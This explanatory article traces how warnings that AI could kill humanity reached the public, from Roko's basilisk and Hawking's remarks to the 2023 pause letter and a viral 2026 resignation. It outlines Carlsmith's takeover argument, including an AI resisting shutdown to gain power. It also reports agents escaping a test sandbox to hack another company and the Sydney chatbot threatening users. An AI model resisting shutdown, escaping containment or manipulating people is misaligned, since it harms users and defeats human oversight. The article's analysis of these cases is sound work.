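# Public Reception of AI Extinction Warnings and the Role of Viral Attention

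## Who warns that AI could end humanity, and what does it mean for the warning to reach the public?

AI extinction warnings are public claims that advanced artificial intelligence could one day kill every human. For roughly two decades, they circulated mostly among a small number of researchers, philosophers and forum writers. They reached a general audience after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at the rival AI company Anthropic, announced his resignation in a thread on the social platform X. The thread drew more than 100 million views, and Anderson Cooper soon interviewed him on CNN.

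Extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI kills all humans. Existential risk also includes a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. AI-risk advocacy is the public effort to persuade people or governments that AI poses an extinction risk and that someone should act on it. Opponents often call the advocates "doomers", a usually hostile label for anyone who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely. Whether the warnings are correct is a separate question from how people received them.

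### The argument in outline

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out the case as six premises while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. In plainer words, and with the point about switching off made explicit, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies become able to build AI systems that outdo the best people at work that brings power, such as science, engineering, strategy and persuasion, and that make and carry out plans in pursuit of a goal.
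2. Companies build these systems and put them to use, because the rewards are large.
3. Giving a system the goal its makers intend is much harder than giving it a goal that only looks right at the time of release.
4. A system with the wrong goal has a reason to gather power and to stop people from switching it off, since a machine that is off achieves nothing.
5. People fail to regain control, and the systems push humanity aside for good.
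6. The loss is final. In the extinction version everyone dies, perhaps because people stood in the way or because the systems took the resources that people live on.

Carlsmith's own sixth premise is the more modest claim that permanent disempowerment would count as an existential catastrophe, whether or not anybody dies. The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, which does not require the machine to be malicious or conscious. Carlsmith compares it with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to spread, whereas a capable system with a conflicting goal would work against the people trying to contain it.

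Each premise depends on the ones before it, so a reader can accept five of them and still reject the conclusion. Carlsmith assigned each premise a rough probability and estimated about a 5 per cent chance of such a catastrophe by 2070. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10 per cent. He had called the original figure highly unstable and said he cared more about laying out the argument than about any particular number.

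All of this concerns loss of control. Another path to disaster is misuse, in which a person uses AI for a biological or cyber attack. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) distinguishes the two, but public discussion often conflates them.

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, rejects the fourth step. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, LeCun (2019) argued that AI never had to evolve and so never developed the survival instinct behind the urge to dominate. He told TIME in January 2024 that people set the systems' goals and that nobody would buy a machine built to take over. But Carlsmith's version doesn't depend on a survival instinct, only on the AI having a goal that power would help it achieve. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether engineers can get goals and safeguards right as the systems improve. LeCun thinks they can, gradually. He still thought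 so after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) reported that he blamed badly designed "sandboxes", the sealed environments meant to hold the agents.

### The advocates and their critics

Forum writers, academics and campaign groups have all warned that AI could end humanity. The earliest were forum writers, above all Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the discussion site LessWrong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for work on the neural networks behind today's AI, spoke up in 2023. Digital Trends reported that Hinton left Google so that he could talk more freely, and that when CBS asked him about AI wiping out humanity,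 he answered, "That's not inconceivable." Bengio said that the systems of the time came nowhere near posing such a danger. The campaign groups include the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, which gathered the signatures for the open letters of 2023.

Company heads and their staff stand out among those who warn, because they are warning about their own product. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, described the bad outcome as "lights-out for all of us" in an interview that Fortune (2023) quoted. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. When Coxon resigned, Hubinger publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Politicians from opposite ends of the political spectrum have recently joined in. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI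 Could End Humanity* describes a Washington forum in September 2026 headlined by the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

Other researchers and campaigners work on present harms, meaning damage AI does already or will do soon, such as biased decisions, misinformation, surveillance and job loss. Critics of the extinction warnings also call these "near-term harms". The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru are among the best known in this group. Many of its members hold the distraction hypothesis, which is that attention to extinction risk reduces the concern, money or regulation devoted to present harms. This hypothesis often rests on two narrower ideas: a finite pool of worry, in which more worry about one danger lowers worry about others, and a finite pool of attention, in which more attention to one danger leaves less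 for the rest. Either could be true without the other, since a person may read less about biased hiring software and worry about it as much as before.

Journalists and researchers commonly describe an "AI safety camp", concerned with catastrophe, opposed to an "AI ethics camp", concerned with present harms. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, call this a caricature and object to the names. They argue that a biased system used by police is a safety problem for the people it affects, and that concern for future generations is an ethical position. They also object to calling present harms "near-term", because discrimination will continue for the foreseeable future.

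Bristow and colleagues find real differences between the AI safety and AI ethics camps. Perhaps the deepest is over how likely it is that somebody will eventually build agents beyond human control. People in the safety camp generally expect this to happen, while people in the ethics camp think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. That disagreement contributes to others about urgency, money and whether the other side is arguing in good faith. The camps also differ in their values, as safety researchers tend to prioritise protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers tend to prioritise the people who carry the heaviest burdens now. Yet Bristow and colleagues also find that neither group trusts the companies to act responsibly, and that both support many of the same regulations.

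"Safety camp" and "ethics camp" are shorthand for what people mainly work on, and many people belong to both or to neither. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) wrote that AI is already causing harm and that constant talk of the end of the world has made the situation worse, which sounds like the ethics camp. But he also defended Coxon against attacks on his character and welcomed what Coxon had revealed about thinking inside the laboratories. LeCun, who works in the industry, dismisses extinction risk.

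### Five stages between a post and a vote

"Reaching the public" can mean five quite different things, and arguments about viral warnings go wrong when people slide from one to another.

Reach is the number of people who encounter a message, whether or not they read or believe it. Comprehension means they understand what the speaker is claiming. Belief means they accept the claim, or find it more likely than before. Salience is how readily the issue comes to mind or how high it ranks among a person's priorities. It can be low even when belief is firm, as many people believe an earthquake will hit their city but seldom think about it. Action is what people do in response, such as voting, donating, writing to a legislator or leaving a job.

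The distinctions follow a model by the psychologist William McGuire that health campaigners still use. *Perceived communication effectiveness in implementation strategies* divides his steps into reception, which runs from exposure to comprehension, and yielding, which runs from a change of attitude to a lasting change in behavior. *Effectiveness and Efficiency of Persuasive Space Graphics*, a study of handwashing among schoolchildren, gives a longer list that includes keeping the message in memory and retrieving it later, which are close to salience. Because campaigns lose part of their audience at every stage, they need very high exposure to have any measurable effect on a population, according to *The VERB™ Campaign Logic Model*, a planning paper for an American health campaign.

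Coxon's thread, for example, received more than 115 million views, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat*. A view here is an impression, or one display of a post on a screen, and one person can produce many. X's *About view counts* confirms that repeat views may count and that authors add to the total by looking at their own posts. The number of people who saw the thread is smaller, and nobody outside X can say by how much.

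A warning can reach people without being understood. The most widely shared line of Coxon's post said that the builders of AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Someone scrolling past it may conclude that the chatbot on her phone is about to turn on her, which Coxon did not mean. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes him telling CNN that current models carry no risk of extinction and that he fears later systems able to improve themselves faster than people can supervise. Hubinger's "more than 10 per cent" was just as easy to misread, and EURweb's *AI Researcher Quits Anthropic with Chilling Warning* told readers that it was his personal estimate, not a forecast by Anthropic. Professional reporters also made mistakes. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* said Coxon had spent three years at Anthropic, though he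 had spent most of that time at OpenAI and less than a year at Anthropic.

A reader who understands the warning may still disagree with it, as Marcus did. If she agrees, she may forget it by evening as she deals with the rent and the school run. If she remembers it, she has to work out what to do about it. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon had failed to answer that question. The complaint is a little unfair, since Coxon urged researchers inside the laboratories to call for different conditions and raised the idea of a temporary ban on improving models. But he appealed directly only to his former colleagues and didn't tell ordinary readers what they could do.

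Losses like these multiply. Suppose 100 million views come from 40 million people, and a quarter of them read past the first line. Half of those readers understand the warning, and one in ten of those who understand it change their minds. If one in five of that group still think about it a month later, and one in a hundred of those write to a legislator, the result is 1,000 letters. These figures are invented, and the real proportions could be far better or far worse. The sequence is also too simple. People can believe a warning they have misunderstood, and a post can prompt a donation from someone who already agreed with the warning. A single senator among the viewers may matter more than a million others.

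Each stage calls for its own kind of evidence.

| Stage | Evidence that bears on it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | View counts, audience figures, web searches | Views are displays, and searchers are only the curious part of the audience |
| Comprehension | Questions about what the message claimed, in surveys or experiments | Few pollsters ask them |
| Belief | Repeated polls; experiments that compare people who saw a message with people who did not | Answers shift with the wording |
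| Salience | Questions about the most important problem; searches over time | Interest can fade within days |
| Action | Votes, donations, letters, new laws | Many other causes push in the same direction |

People who chose to follow the speaker account for little of a message's reach. Amplification is the extra reach a message gains from a platform's ranking system, large accounts, press coverage or payment. Opponents can also amplify a message by accident, as in the Streisand effect, where an attempt to suppress information makes it more widely known.

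Experiments are the best way to find out whether a message changes minds, but by design they skip the first stage, which is getting people's attention. *Improving Health Literacy Responsiveness*, a study of brochures in doctors' waiting rooms, points out that researchers usually hand people the message, so people pay attention because of the research setting and not the material. A text that persuades half the people who must read it will have little effect on a platform where almost everyone scrolls past it.

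Polls, by contrast, catch people in their ordinary state, but one poll cannot show what changed their views. The research firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, within days of Coxon's thread, and Politico's headline was that 63 per cent think AI could destroy humanity. The breakdown in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) is less dramatic: 17 per cent thought destruction almost certain, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. Those figures come without earlier results for the same question. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares results from 2023 and 2026, but it measures how many people are worried, and worry reflects both what people believe and how much the issue is on their minds. In the Politico poll, 48 per cent also favoured a pause in developing more advanced models, while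 31 per cent wanted development to continue. Answering a pollster, unlike voting or donating, does not require people to give anything up.

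## How did outsiders hear of the argument before ChatGPT?

People outside the field who had heard of AI extinction before late 2022 had probably heard of it through a scandal on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, or through a handful of remarks by famous people, above all Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. The scandal was over a thought experiment that became known as Roko's basilisk. People learned little from either source about why an AI might be dangerous.

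### Roko's post

On 23 July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted an argument about a superintelligent AI that turns out well. *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, a sceptics' site whose editors are hostile to LessWrong, gives a detailed account of it. In plain terms the argument goes like this:

1. People eventually build a superintelligent AI that cares about human welfare.
2. More than 150,000 people die every day, and the AI could have saved many of them if it had existed sooner. It would therefore want people in the past to have hurried.
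3. So it might commit itself to punishing anyone who knew what was at stake and did not give all they could. If the person is long dead, it punishes a simulated copy.
4. The punishment comes too late to change the past directly. But somebody in 2010 who foresees it may give more money to escape it, and in that sense the threat works before the AI exists.
5. The threat works only on people who have thought of it, so reading the argument puts the reader in danger.

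The idea's name comes from the last step. A basilisk is a legendary serpent that kills with a look, and the science fiction writer David Langford had used the word for an image that destroys the mind of anyone who sees it.

Yudkowsky had proposed an AI that would carry out what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. Roko argued that such an AI might resort to blackmail. He was asking for a design that could not threaten the people trying to help, not for donations. He also suggested that worried donors could escape the threat by buying a lottery ticket and firmly resolving to donate the winnings, because on the interpretation of quantum mechanics that Yudkowsky favoured, some version of the donor would win.

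Other users soon found flaws in the argument. Once the AI exists, torturing copies of the dead uses up resources and gains it nothing. A person who ignores all threats of this kind also gives the AI no reason to make them. Yudkowsky made the second point in an angry reply, partly in capital letters, and called Roko an idiot. He wrote that an AI could have a motive for blackmail only if people imagined the blackmail in enough detail, so publishing the idea was reckless. Within four hours he had deleted the post and the comments, saying the post had psychologically damaged some readers, and banned the subject.

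The ban lasted until October 2015. Moderators searched the site for mentions. One user threatened to retaliate for each deletion by emailing right-wing bloggers, hoping to provoke harmful regulation that would make a catastrophe slightly more likely. Roko deleted everything he had written on the site and left. He later wrote that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas.

Yudkowsky later called deleting Roko's post "a huge mistake". He said he had never thought Roko was right, but was shocked that someone who believed he had found an idea that would get its readers tortured had posted it publicly. He also feared that a repaired version of the argument might work. Outsiders, though, could not tell from the deletion alone whether he believed the argument or just thought nobody should publish such things.

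### How the story left the forum

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a paragraph about it to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong. The editor described an idea so horrible that Yudkowsky had to censor it, and said the forum's members "really do believe that". The paragraph grew into a separate article. Since LessWrong users could not discuss the idea on their own site, RationalWiki remained the main place to read about it for several years. Frightened LessWrong readers began emailing RationalWiki's editors, who added a section to reassure them. According to *Roko's basilisk*, the comments that moderators removed were mostly counterarguments, which made rebuttals hard to find for the people who most needed them.

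The story then reached general audiences. On 15 June 2014 a user of MetaFilter, a site for sharing links on any subject, posted *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014), which reproduced RationalWiki's sentences about readers in "serious psychological distress". A month later David Auerbach's Slate article "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time" described LessWrong's members as freaked out by the basilisk. The webcomic xkcd also mentioned it that year. Business Insider told its readers that the moral was to help the robots or be killed by them.

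LessWrong's side was harder to find. In *Todays xkcd*, a forum thread about the comic, one user complained that the official position was "buried in comments with long chains of references" and could not compete with a well-formatted article, even a misleading one.

Outsiders heard of a strange thought experiment and a ban, and many naturally concluded that the forum's members believed in the basilisk, though most did not. In a 2016 survey of current and former LessWrong users, 1,469 people answered a question about whether Roko's argument was correct. Of these, 72 per cent said no, 23 per cent accepted the argument but thought its conclusions did not apply for other reasons, and 5 per cent said yes. Eight of the 75 people who said yes also said they did not know what the basilisk was. The survey is a weak guide to opinion in July 2010 because respondents chose to take part and answered six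 years after the event. Still, even *Roko's basilisk* acknowledges that the comments under the original post included extensive refutations.

RationalWiki's editors preferred another result from the same survey, that about a fifth of respondents had at some time felt anxious about the basilisk. More than half of those added that they worry about everything. Ninety-three people, about 6 per cent, gave a day or more as the longest time they had spent worrying. The two sets of answers are compatible, because people can be frightened by an argument they think is wrong. But Auerbach's readers were likely to conclude, wrongly, that the forum's members had accepted the argument.

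Outsiders also missed the main argument. In Carlsmith's version, the danger comes from an AI with the wrong goal, whereas Roko's AI has the goal its makers wanted and threatens people out of benevolence. Somebody could know the basilisk well, find it ridiculous and never have heard the argument that worried the people on the forum. Yudkowsky himself did not present that argument to a mass audience until his media appearances in 2023.

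### Did the ban make the basilisk famous?

RationalWiki's editors explicitly attribute the basilisk's fame to the Streisand effect, and LessWrong's defenders came to agree that the ban had backfired. The two sides agreed on little else, so their agreement is some evidence, but both were involved in the events and neither measured the ban's effect.

Some evidence does not rest on their impressions. LessWrong users had posted plenty of other silly extrapolations from the forum's ideas. Almost all of them met with downvotes and silence, according to *Roko's basilisk*, but the post that Yudkowsky banned became famous. There is also evidence of the copying besides the passage on MetaFilter. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, a scholarly article that treats such thought experiments as a form of implicit religion, cites the deleted post from RationalWiki's copy. In the 2016 survey, about a fifth of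 those who said where they had read the argument named RationalWiki, and roughly as many named Roko's own post. That post was up for only about four hours, so many in the second group had presumably read a copy as well.

The timing fits less well with the idea that the ban attracted people to the argument. The name "Roko's basilisk" dates from early 2011 and, by RationalWiki's account, began to trend on Google only in late 2012, more than two years after the deletion. The Slate article appeared four years after the deletion. The basilisk also kept spreading after October 2015, when the ban ended. In 2018, a character in the HBO comedy *Silicon Valley* cited it as his reason for working on an AI.

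Another explanation is that the idea is fun to pass on. Telling a friend about the basilisk supposedly dooms the friend, which makes it a good joke. The MetaFilter post warned readers that they might now be in danger of eternal torture. A Twitter user quoted on RationalWiki compared it to the Game, a prank in which anyone who thinks of the Game loses, and had retweeted it so that all his friends would lose too. A horror story like this might have spread even without a ban.

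Selection bias is another reason one famous deletion can't show that deleting a post usually spreads its contents. Nobody hears about the posts that moderators delete successfully, so the famous cases are nearly all failures. A proper test would compare many deleted posts with similar ones that moderators left alone.

The ban probably helped outsiders hear of the argument, but its clearest effect was on what they heard. It gave journalists a story about a forbidden idea and a group of people who seemed to fear it, and it hid the forum's own rebuttals. How many extra readers the ban brought is unknown.

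### Hawking, Musk and the open letter

In 2014 Musk and Hawking brought the warning to a much larger audience. Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, wrote on Twitter in August that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk* reported the remark again that autumn. In the same tweet he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which gave the public direct access to the specialists' argument if they were prepared to read a whole book.

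Musk's best-known warning came on 24 October 2014 at an aerospace conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), he was answering a question from the audience when he guessed that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. He compared its makers to a man who summons a demon, sure that his pentagram and holy water will control it. He also said he was increasingly inclined to favour national or international oversight of AI. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, retold the remark for TIME from a Washington Post report, and Fortune republished the piece three days after the talk. Many readers therefore got Musk's answer third-hand, under a headline about the demon. A later magazine profile, excerpted in ArtsJournal's *Why Elon Musk And Other Big Thinkers Are Worried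 About The Threat*, dates the moment his views "first went viral" to this talk, though the journalist gives no readership figures.

Hawking's warning was just as incidental, coming in reply to an interviewer's question about the new software he used to speak, which contained a basic form of AI. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* quotes his answer: "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) adds his reasoning that such a system would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, while humans, held back by slow biological evolution, could not compete.

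This was closer to the real argument than anything in the basilisk story. Hawking was describing machines that overtake people, and Musk was describing makers who overrate their control. Both remarks lacked Carlsmith's fourth step, the reason a machine without malice would come into conflict with people. Readers had to supply a motive themselves, and they already knew one from films. AFP's reporter compared Hawking's scenario to the "Terminator" movies. When LeCun attacked the whole idea in 2019, he told people not to fear the Terminator, which was probably the only version of the idea that many of his readers knew.

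Some researchers thought the coverage had gone too far. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni felt that a one-sided focus on the risks was giving the field a bad name. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which had Hawking and Musk on its scientific advisory board, published an open letter meant to bring the two groups together. More than 150 people signed at first, including Hawking, Musk, the founders of the AI company DeepMind, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI.

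The January 2015 letter was mild. Its four paragraphs said that AI might help to eradicate disease and poverty, and asked for research on how to get the benefits while avoiding "potential pitfalls". A twelve-page companion document discussed driverless cars, autonomous weapons, privacy and jobs before the possible loss of control over a superintelligence. Bart Selman of Cornell University, a signatory, said the letter was supposed to inform the public, not alarm it. One headline that week nevertheless said experts had pledged "to rein in AI research", although they had asked for more research of a particular kind. The letter also gave outsiders a list of names, which made it harder to describe the worry as the hobby of one physicist and one businessman.

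In 2018, the press learned that Musk was dating the musician Grimes and that the couple had bonded over a pun on Roko's basilisk, the thought experiment behind the forum scandal. Grimes had already made a music video with a character called "Rococo Basilisk" who, she explained, was doomed to eternal torture by an AI but was also a bit like Marie Antoinette. Journalists now had to explain the thought experiment to readers who were mainly interested in the relationship. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* explained it through Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from 1960 in which a player chooses between boxes of money after a near-perfect predictor has filled them according to the choice it foresees. The paradox is a fair introduction to Roko's reasoning, but it teaches readers about prediction and choice rather than the problem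 of giving a machine the right goal.

The blog post *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) described the basilisk as "basically a meme used to mock" LessWrong, or tech geeks in general. The blogger was interested enough to go through the premises but was still unsure, after ten years of coverage, how seriously the forum had taken the idea.

### How much did people talk about it?

A small sample of tweets gives some idea of how often existential risk came up in ordinary talk about AI. For *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2020), Krafft, Young and colleagues collected 300 tweets over three weeks in April and May 2019 by searching for "AI" and "artificial intelligence". One researcher sorted the tweets by hand, and a second checked a random selection. Of the 172 that were about artificial intelligence, 8 concerned existential risk, 7 oppression and discrimination, and 6 economic inequality.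 About a quarter were on positive or neutral themes such as modernisation.

Eight out of 172 tweets is a little under 5 per cent. Even if the tweets were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 9 per cent, and the differences between 8, 7 and 6 are too small to be meaningful. The paper's arithmetic is also slightly off. Krafft and colleagues say that 15 per cent of the relevant tweets touched on at least one of the three issues, but the three counts add up to 21, which is at most 12 per cent. They read the result as a sign of significant public concern, which is generous because a tweet about extinction may be joking or mocking, and a count of tweets doesn't show how many people saw them. A search for the word "AI" also can't show how often people talked about AI overall. The sample does suggest that extinction was part of the conversation in 2019 but far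 from dominating it.

Krafft and colleagues also cite a British survey in which 622 respondents described AI in their own words. A quarter of them (155) treated it as another name for robots, and would have understood a warning about AI as a warning about robots.

Experts were more familiar with the issue but divided over it. In the same paper's survey of 98 AI researchers, 42 per cent agreed that a possible existential threat was a relevant issue for AI research and development, while more than 80 per cent said the same of economic inequality and of discrimination. A reporter who phoned a researcher for comment in 2019 could easily have reached one who thought the issue irrelevant.

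### The engineer and the chatbot

The last big AI story before ChatGPT was about sentience rather than extinction. In June 2022 the Washington Post reported that Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, believed the company's conversational system LaMDA was sentient, meaning that it had feelings and experiences. He published conversations in which the system produced text about a deep fear of being turned off. Google said the evidence did not support him, put him on leave and dismissed him in July.

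Lemoine's claim drew wide attention to whether a machine can suffer and what people would owe it if it could. Extinction risk doesn't depend on the answer, but LaMDA's sentences about being turned off made the two issues easy to confuse. They sound like Carlsmith's fourth step, in which an AI stops people from switching it off. But a program trained on human writing can produce a plea for its life without having a plan to protect itself or the means to carry one out. Readers who agreed with most experts that Lemoine was wrong about LaMDA's feelings had learned nothing from that about whether a later system might be dangerous.

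## How did ChatGPT turn a specialist argument into front-page news?

When Blake Lemoine made his claim about LaMDA in June 2022, readers could not test it because Google kept the system almost entirely to itself. On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could try for free. It gained a million users within days (Pedersen, 2024, *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch*). By the following November, governments were discussing catastrophic AI risk at a summit in England.

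ChatGPT and its rivals probably account for most of the growth in AI coverage over that year. Campaigners and well-known scientists supplied much of the language about extinction. The two influences are often hard to separate because the campaigners built their appeals around the new chatbots.

### What the chatbot contributed

ChatGPT made AI extinction risk harder to dismiss as science fiction. It didn't change the argument, whose six premises Carlsmith had already published. But the first premise, that companies will become able to build systems that outperform people at work that brings power, had required readers to imagine something they had never seen. Now they could watch a program write a passable school essay in seconds. The essay was far from superhuman science or strategy, and it was no evidence that an AI would resist being switched off.

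Reporters also gained regular news pegs, current events that justify running a story. In 2014 the BBC got Hawking's view of AI only because an interviewer asked about his speech software. From December 2022, a product launch, an exam result or an embarrassing mistake gave reporters a reason nearly every week to call an expert and ask where AI was heading.

Finally, the public was already looking for information about AI. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) shows that Google searches for "AI" surged straight after ChatGPT's launch, almost four months before the first of 2023's open letters. Campaigners usually have to create interest in their subject before they can persuade anyone, but in 2023 they could address people who were already searching for it.

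### From Sydney to GPT-4

Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI, added a chatbot to its search engine Bing on 7 February 2023. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that "a race starts today". Early testers found that in long conversations the chatbot called itself Sydney, an internal code name, and produced threats and declarations of love. On 16 February the New York Times published a columnist's two-hour conversation with the chatbot, in which it urged him to leave his wife. The headline on the transcript included the chatbot's words "I want to be alive."

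The story technology journalists were bringing to general readers was about a weird machine rather than the end of humanity. Sydney's lines were no better evidence of a plan than LaMDA's had been. But they were relevant to Carlsmith's third premise, that giving a system the intended goal is hard, because one of the world's largest companies had released a product that behaved in ways its makers plainly had not wanted.

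In the same month, TIME's cover story on the race between AI companies warned that future AIs able to improve themselves "could potentially wipe out humanity". Techdirt's *Overwhelmed By All The Generative AI Headlines?* (2023), published on 1 March, mocked that line along with the Sydney stories, and complained of a "strange synergy" between people who exaggerate what AI can do and people who spread fear about it. Both the extinction warnings and the backlash against them were therefore in print before any of that year's open letters.

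Meanwhile, on 20 February, Yudkowsky appeared on Bankless, a podcast for cryptocurrency investors, whose hosts had planned to ask what AI would mean for their industry. He told them that he expected AI to kill everyone and saw little hope of preventing it. They called the episode "We're All Gonna Die". Bankless had a niche audience, but a different one from LessWrong's, and its listeners heard the argument from Yudkowsky himself instead of through a story about a banned thought experiment. Other podcasters soon invited him.

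OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable successor to the model behind ChatGPT, on 14 March. OpenAI reported that it scored in about the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, where the older model had scored in about the bottom tenth. GPT-4 impressed people, and it also meant campaigners could ask companies to build nothing more powerful than a system people had heard of.

### The pause letter

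In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the mild open letter of 2015, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The new letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to one quickly.

Sources disagree about when the letter appeared. The institute's page says it was published on 22 March, and many later accounts repeat that date. But the New York Times and the Guardian reported the letter on 29 March, and *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), from Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, says he and the others signed it that day. They can't all have signed then, because the institute that published the letter had been collecting experts' signatures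 privately for weeks. Probably 22 March is the date on the document, and the public heard of it about a week later. If so, the letter could have affected March's count of news stories only in the last few days of the month.

The letter's signatories included Musk, Bengio, Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reports more than 1,800 signatories by 31 March, and the institute's page later showed 31,810. Few of them can have heard about the letter from the institute itself. *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* (Akhil, 2023) presented it to some 25,000 subscribers on 31 March, when the world's largest news organisations had already been covering it for two days.

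The letter's signatories asked whether people should automate all the jobs, develop "nonhuman minds" that might eventually replace humanity, risk losing control of their civilisation, or let machines flood the news with propaganda. Readers worried about propaganda and readers worried about superintelligence could each agree with part of it. The word "extinction" does not occur in the letter, and "existential" occurs only in the titles of two works in the references.

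This breadth helped the institute gather signatures but left the letter open to attack. The letter's first reference is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the harms of large language models by Bender, Gebru and two colleagues. Bender and Gebru are both critics of extinction warnings, and Gebru called the letter sensational. Reuters found four experts who objected to how the campaign had used their work. The institute presumably hoped to show that the research literature widely supported its concerns, but within three days reporters had a story about experts disowning the letter.

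The signatures also caused trouble because anyone could fill in the form, and pranksters signed as other people. Early lists included Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, neither of whom had signed. The institute removed false names as people noticed them. They were a tiny share of the total, but they made the list harder to trust and let sceptics talk about the signatures instead of the letter.

Musk also drew attention to the letter, but much of the coverage was about him. The New York Times and the Guardian both named him in their headlines, and Reuters called the letter a "Musk-backed campaign". Reuters later corrected its story, which had described the Musk Foundation as the institute's primary donor when it was a major one.

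The signatories had made a specific demand, so the debate was largely about whether a pause was a good idea, and people could take part without deciding whether AI might kill them. Altman said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to stop would solve anything. Others objected that nobody could enforce a pause, or that the campaign diverted attention from present harms. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) corrected some misunderstandings, explaining that the institute was not proposing a ban on all AI research or on products already for sale.

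### Yudkowsky in TIME and at the White House

Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little, so he did not sign it. On 29 March, the day the letter became news, TIME published his article arguing for an indefinite worldwide halt. He wrote that if people built a superhumanly intelligent AI in anything like current circumstances, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He wanted governments to enforce the halt by treaty and to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

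The next day Peter Doocy, a Fox News correspondent, read Karine Jean-Pierre, the White House press secretary, the line about everyone dying and asked whether she agreed that it did not sound good. People laughed. Jean-Pierre remarked on his delivery, then said that the administration was working on the risks of AI.

Doocy's deadpan question invited a laugh, so the laughter is weak evidence that officials did not take the danger seriously, although people worried about extinction have often cited it as proof. The exchange is better evidence of how fast the claim was spreading. A month earlier Yudkowsky had been explaining it to cryptocurrency investors, and now a reporter was asking the president's spokeswoman about it on live television. Fox News was also new to the subject. In the year of articles that Ryazanov and colleagues collected, only about 1 per cent of its AI coverage dated from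 before ChatGPT.

### Why experts signed

In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at MIT, examined whether the professors who signed the pause letter all feared extinction and wanted a six-month pause. They contacted the first hundred signatories with public email addresses, along with nearly all the early signatories connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, 21 through interviews and the rest through online forms.

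Almost none of the respondents had signed hoping for an actual pause, and several thought a six-month pause was unrealistic or the wrong remedy. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that any signatory had expected one. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, another computer scientist, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

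The letter's signatories mainly wanted to be heard. Some wanted to give companies an excuse to be careful, believing that each was rushing because it expected the others to rush. Others hoped that regulators would act or that the public would pay attention. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave predictably in unfamiliar situations, said that even if the moratorium failed, he would be happy if the letter drew attention to risks and proposed rules, which it did within a week.

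Most of the respondents' fears were about present or near-future problems such as misinformation, fraud, people growing attached to chatbots, job losses and the concentration of power in a few companies. A few worried about extinction. James Koppel, a software specialist, argued that even a 1 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to build it. But Struckman and Kupiec, borrowing an anonymous signatory's words, report that a large majority did not envision the "apocalyptic scenario" in parts of the letter. The respondents shared a feeling that development was moving too fast. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, compared it to building a new kind of bridge and letting the public try it out.

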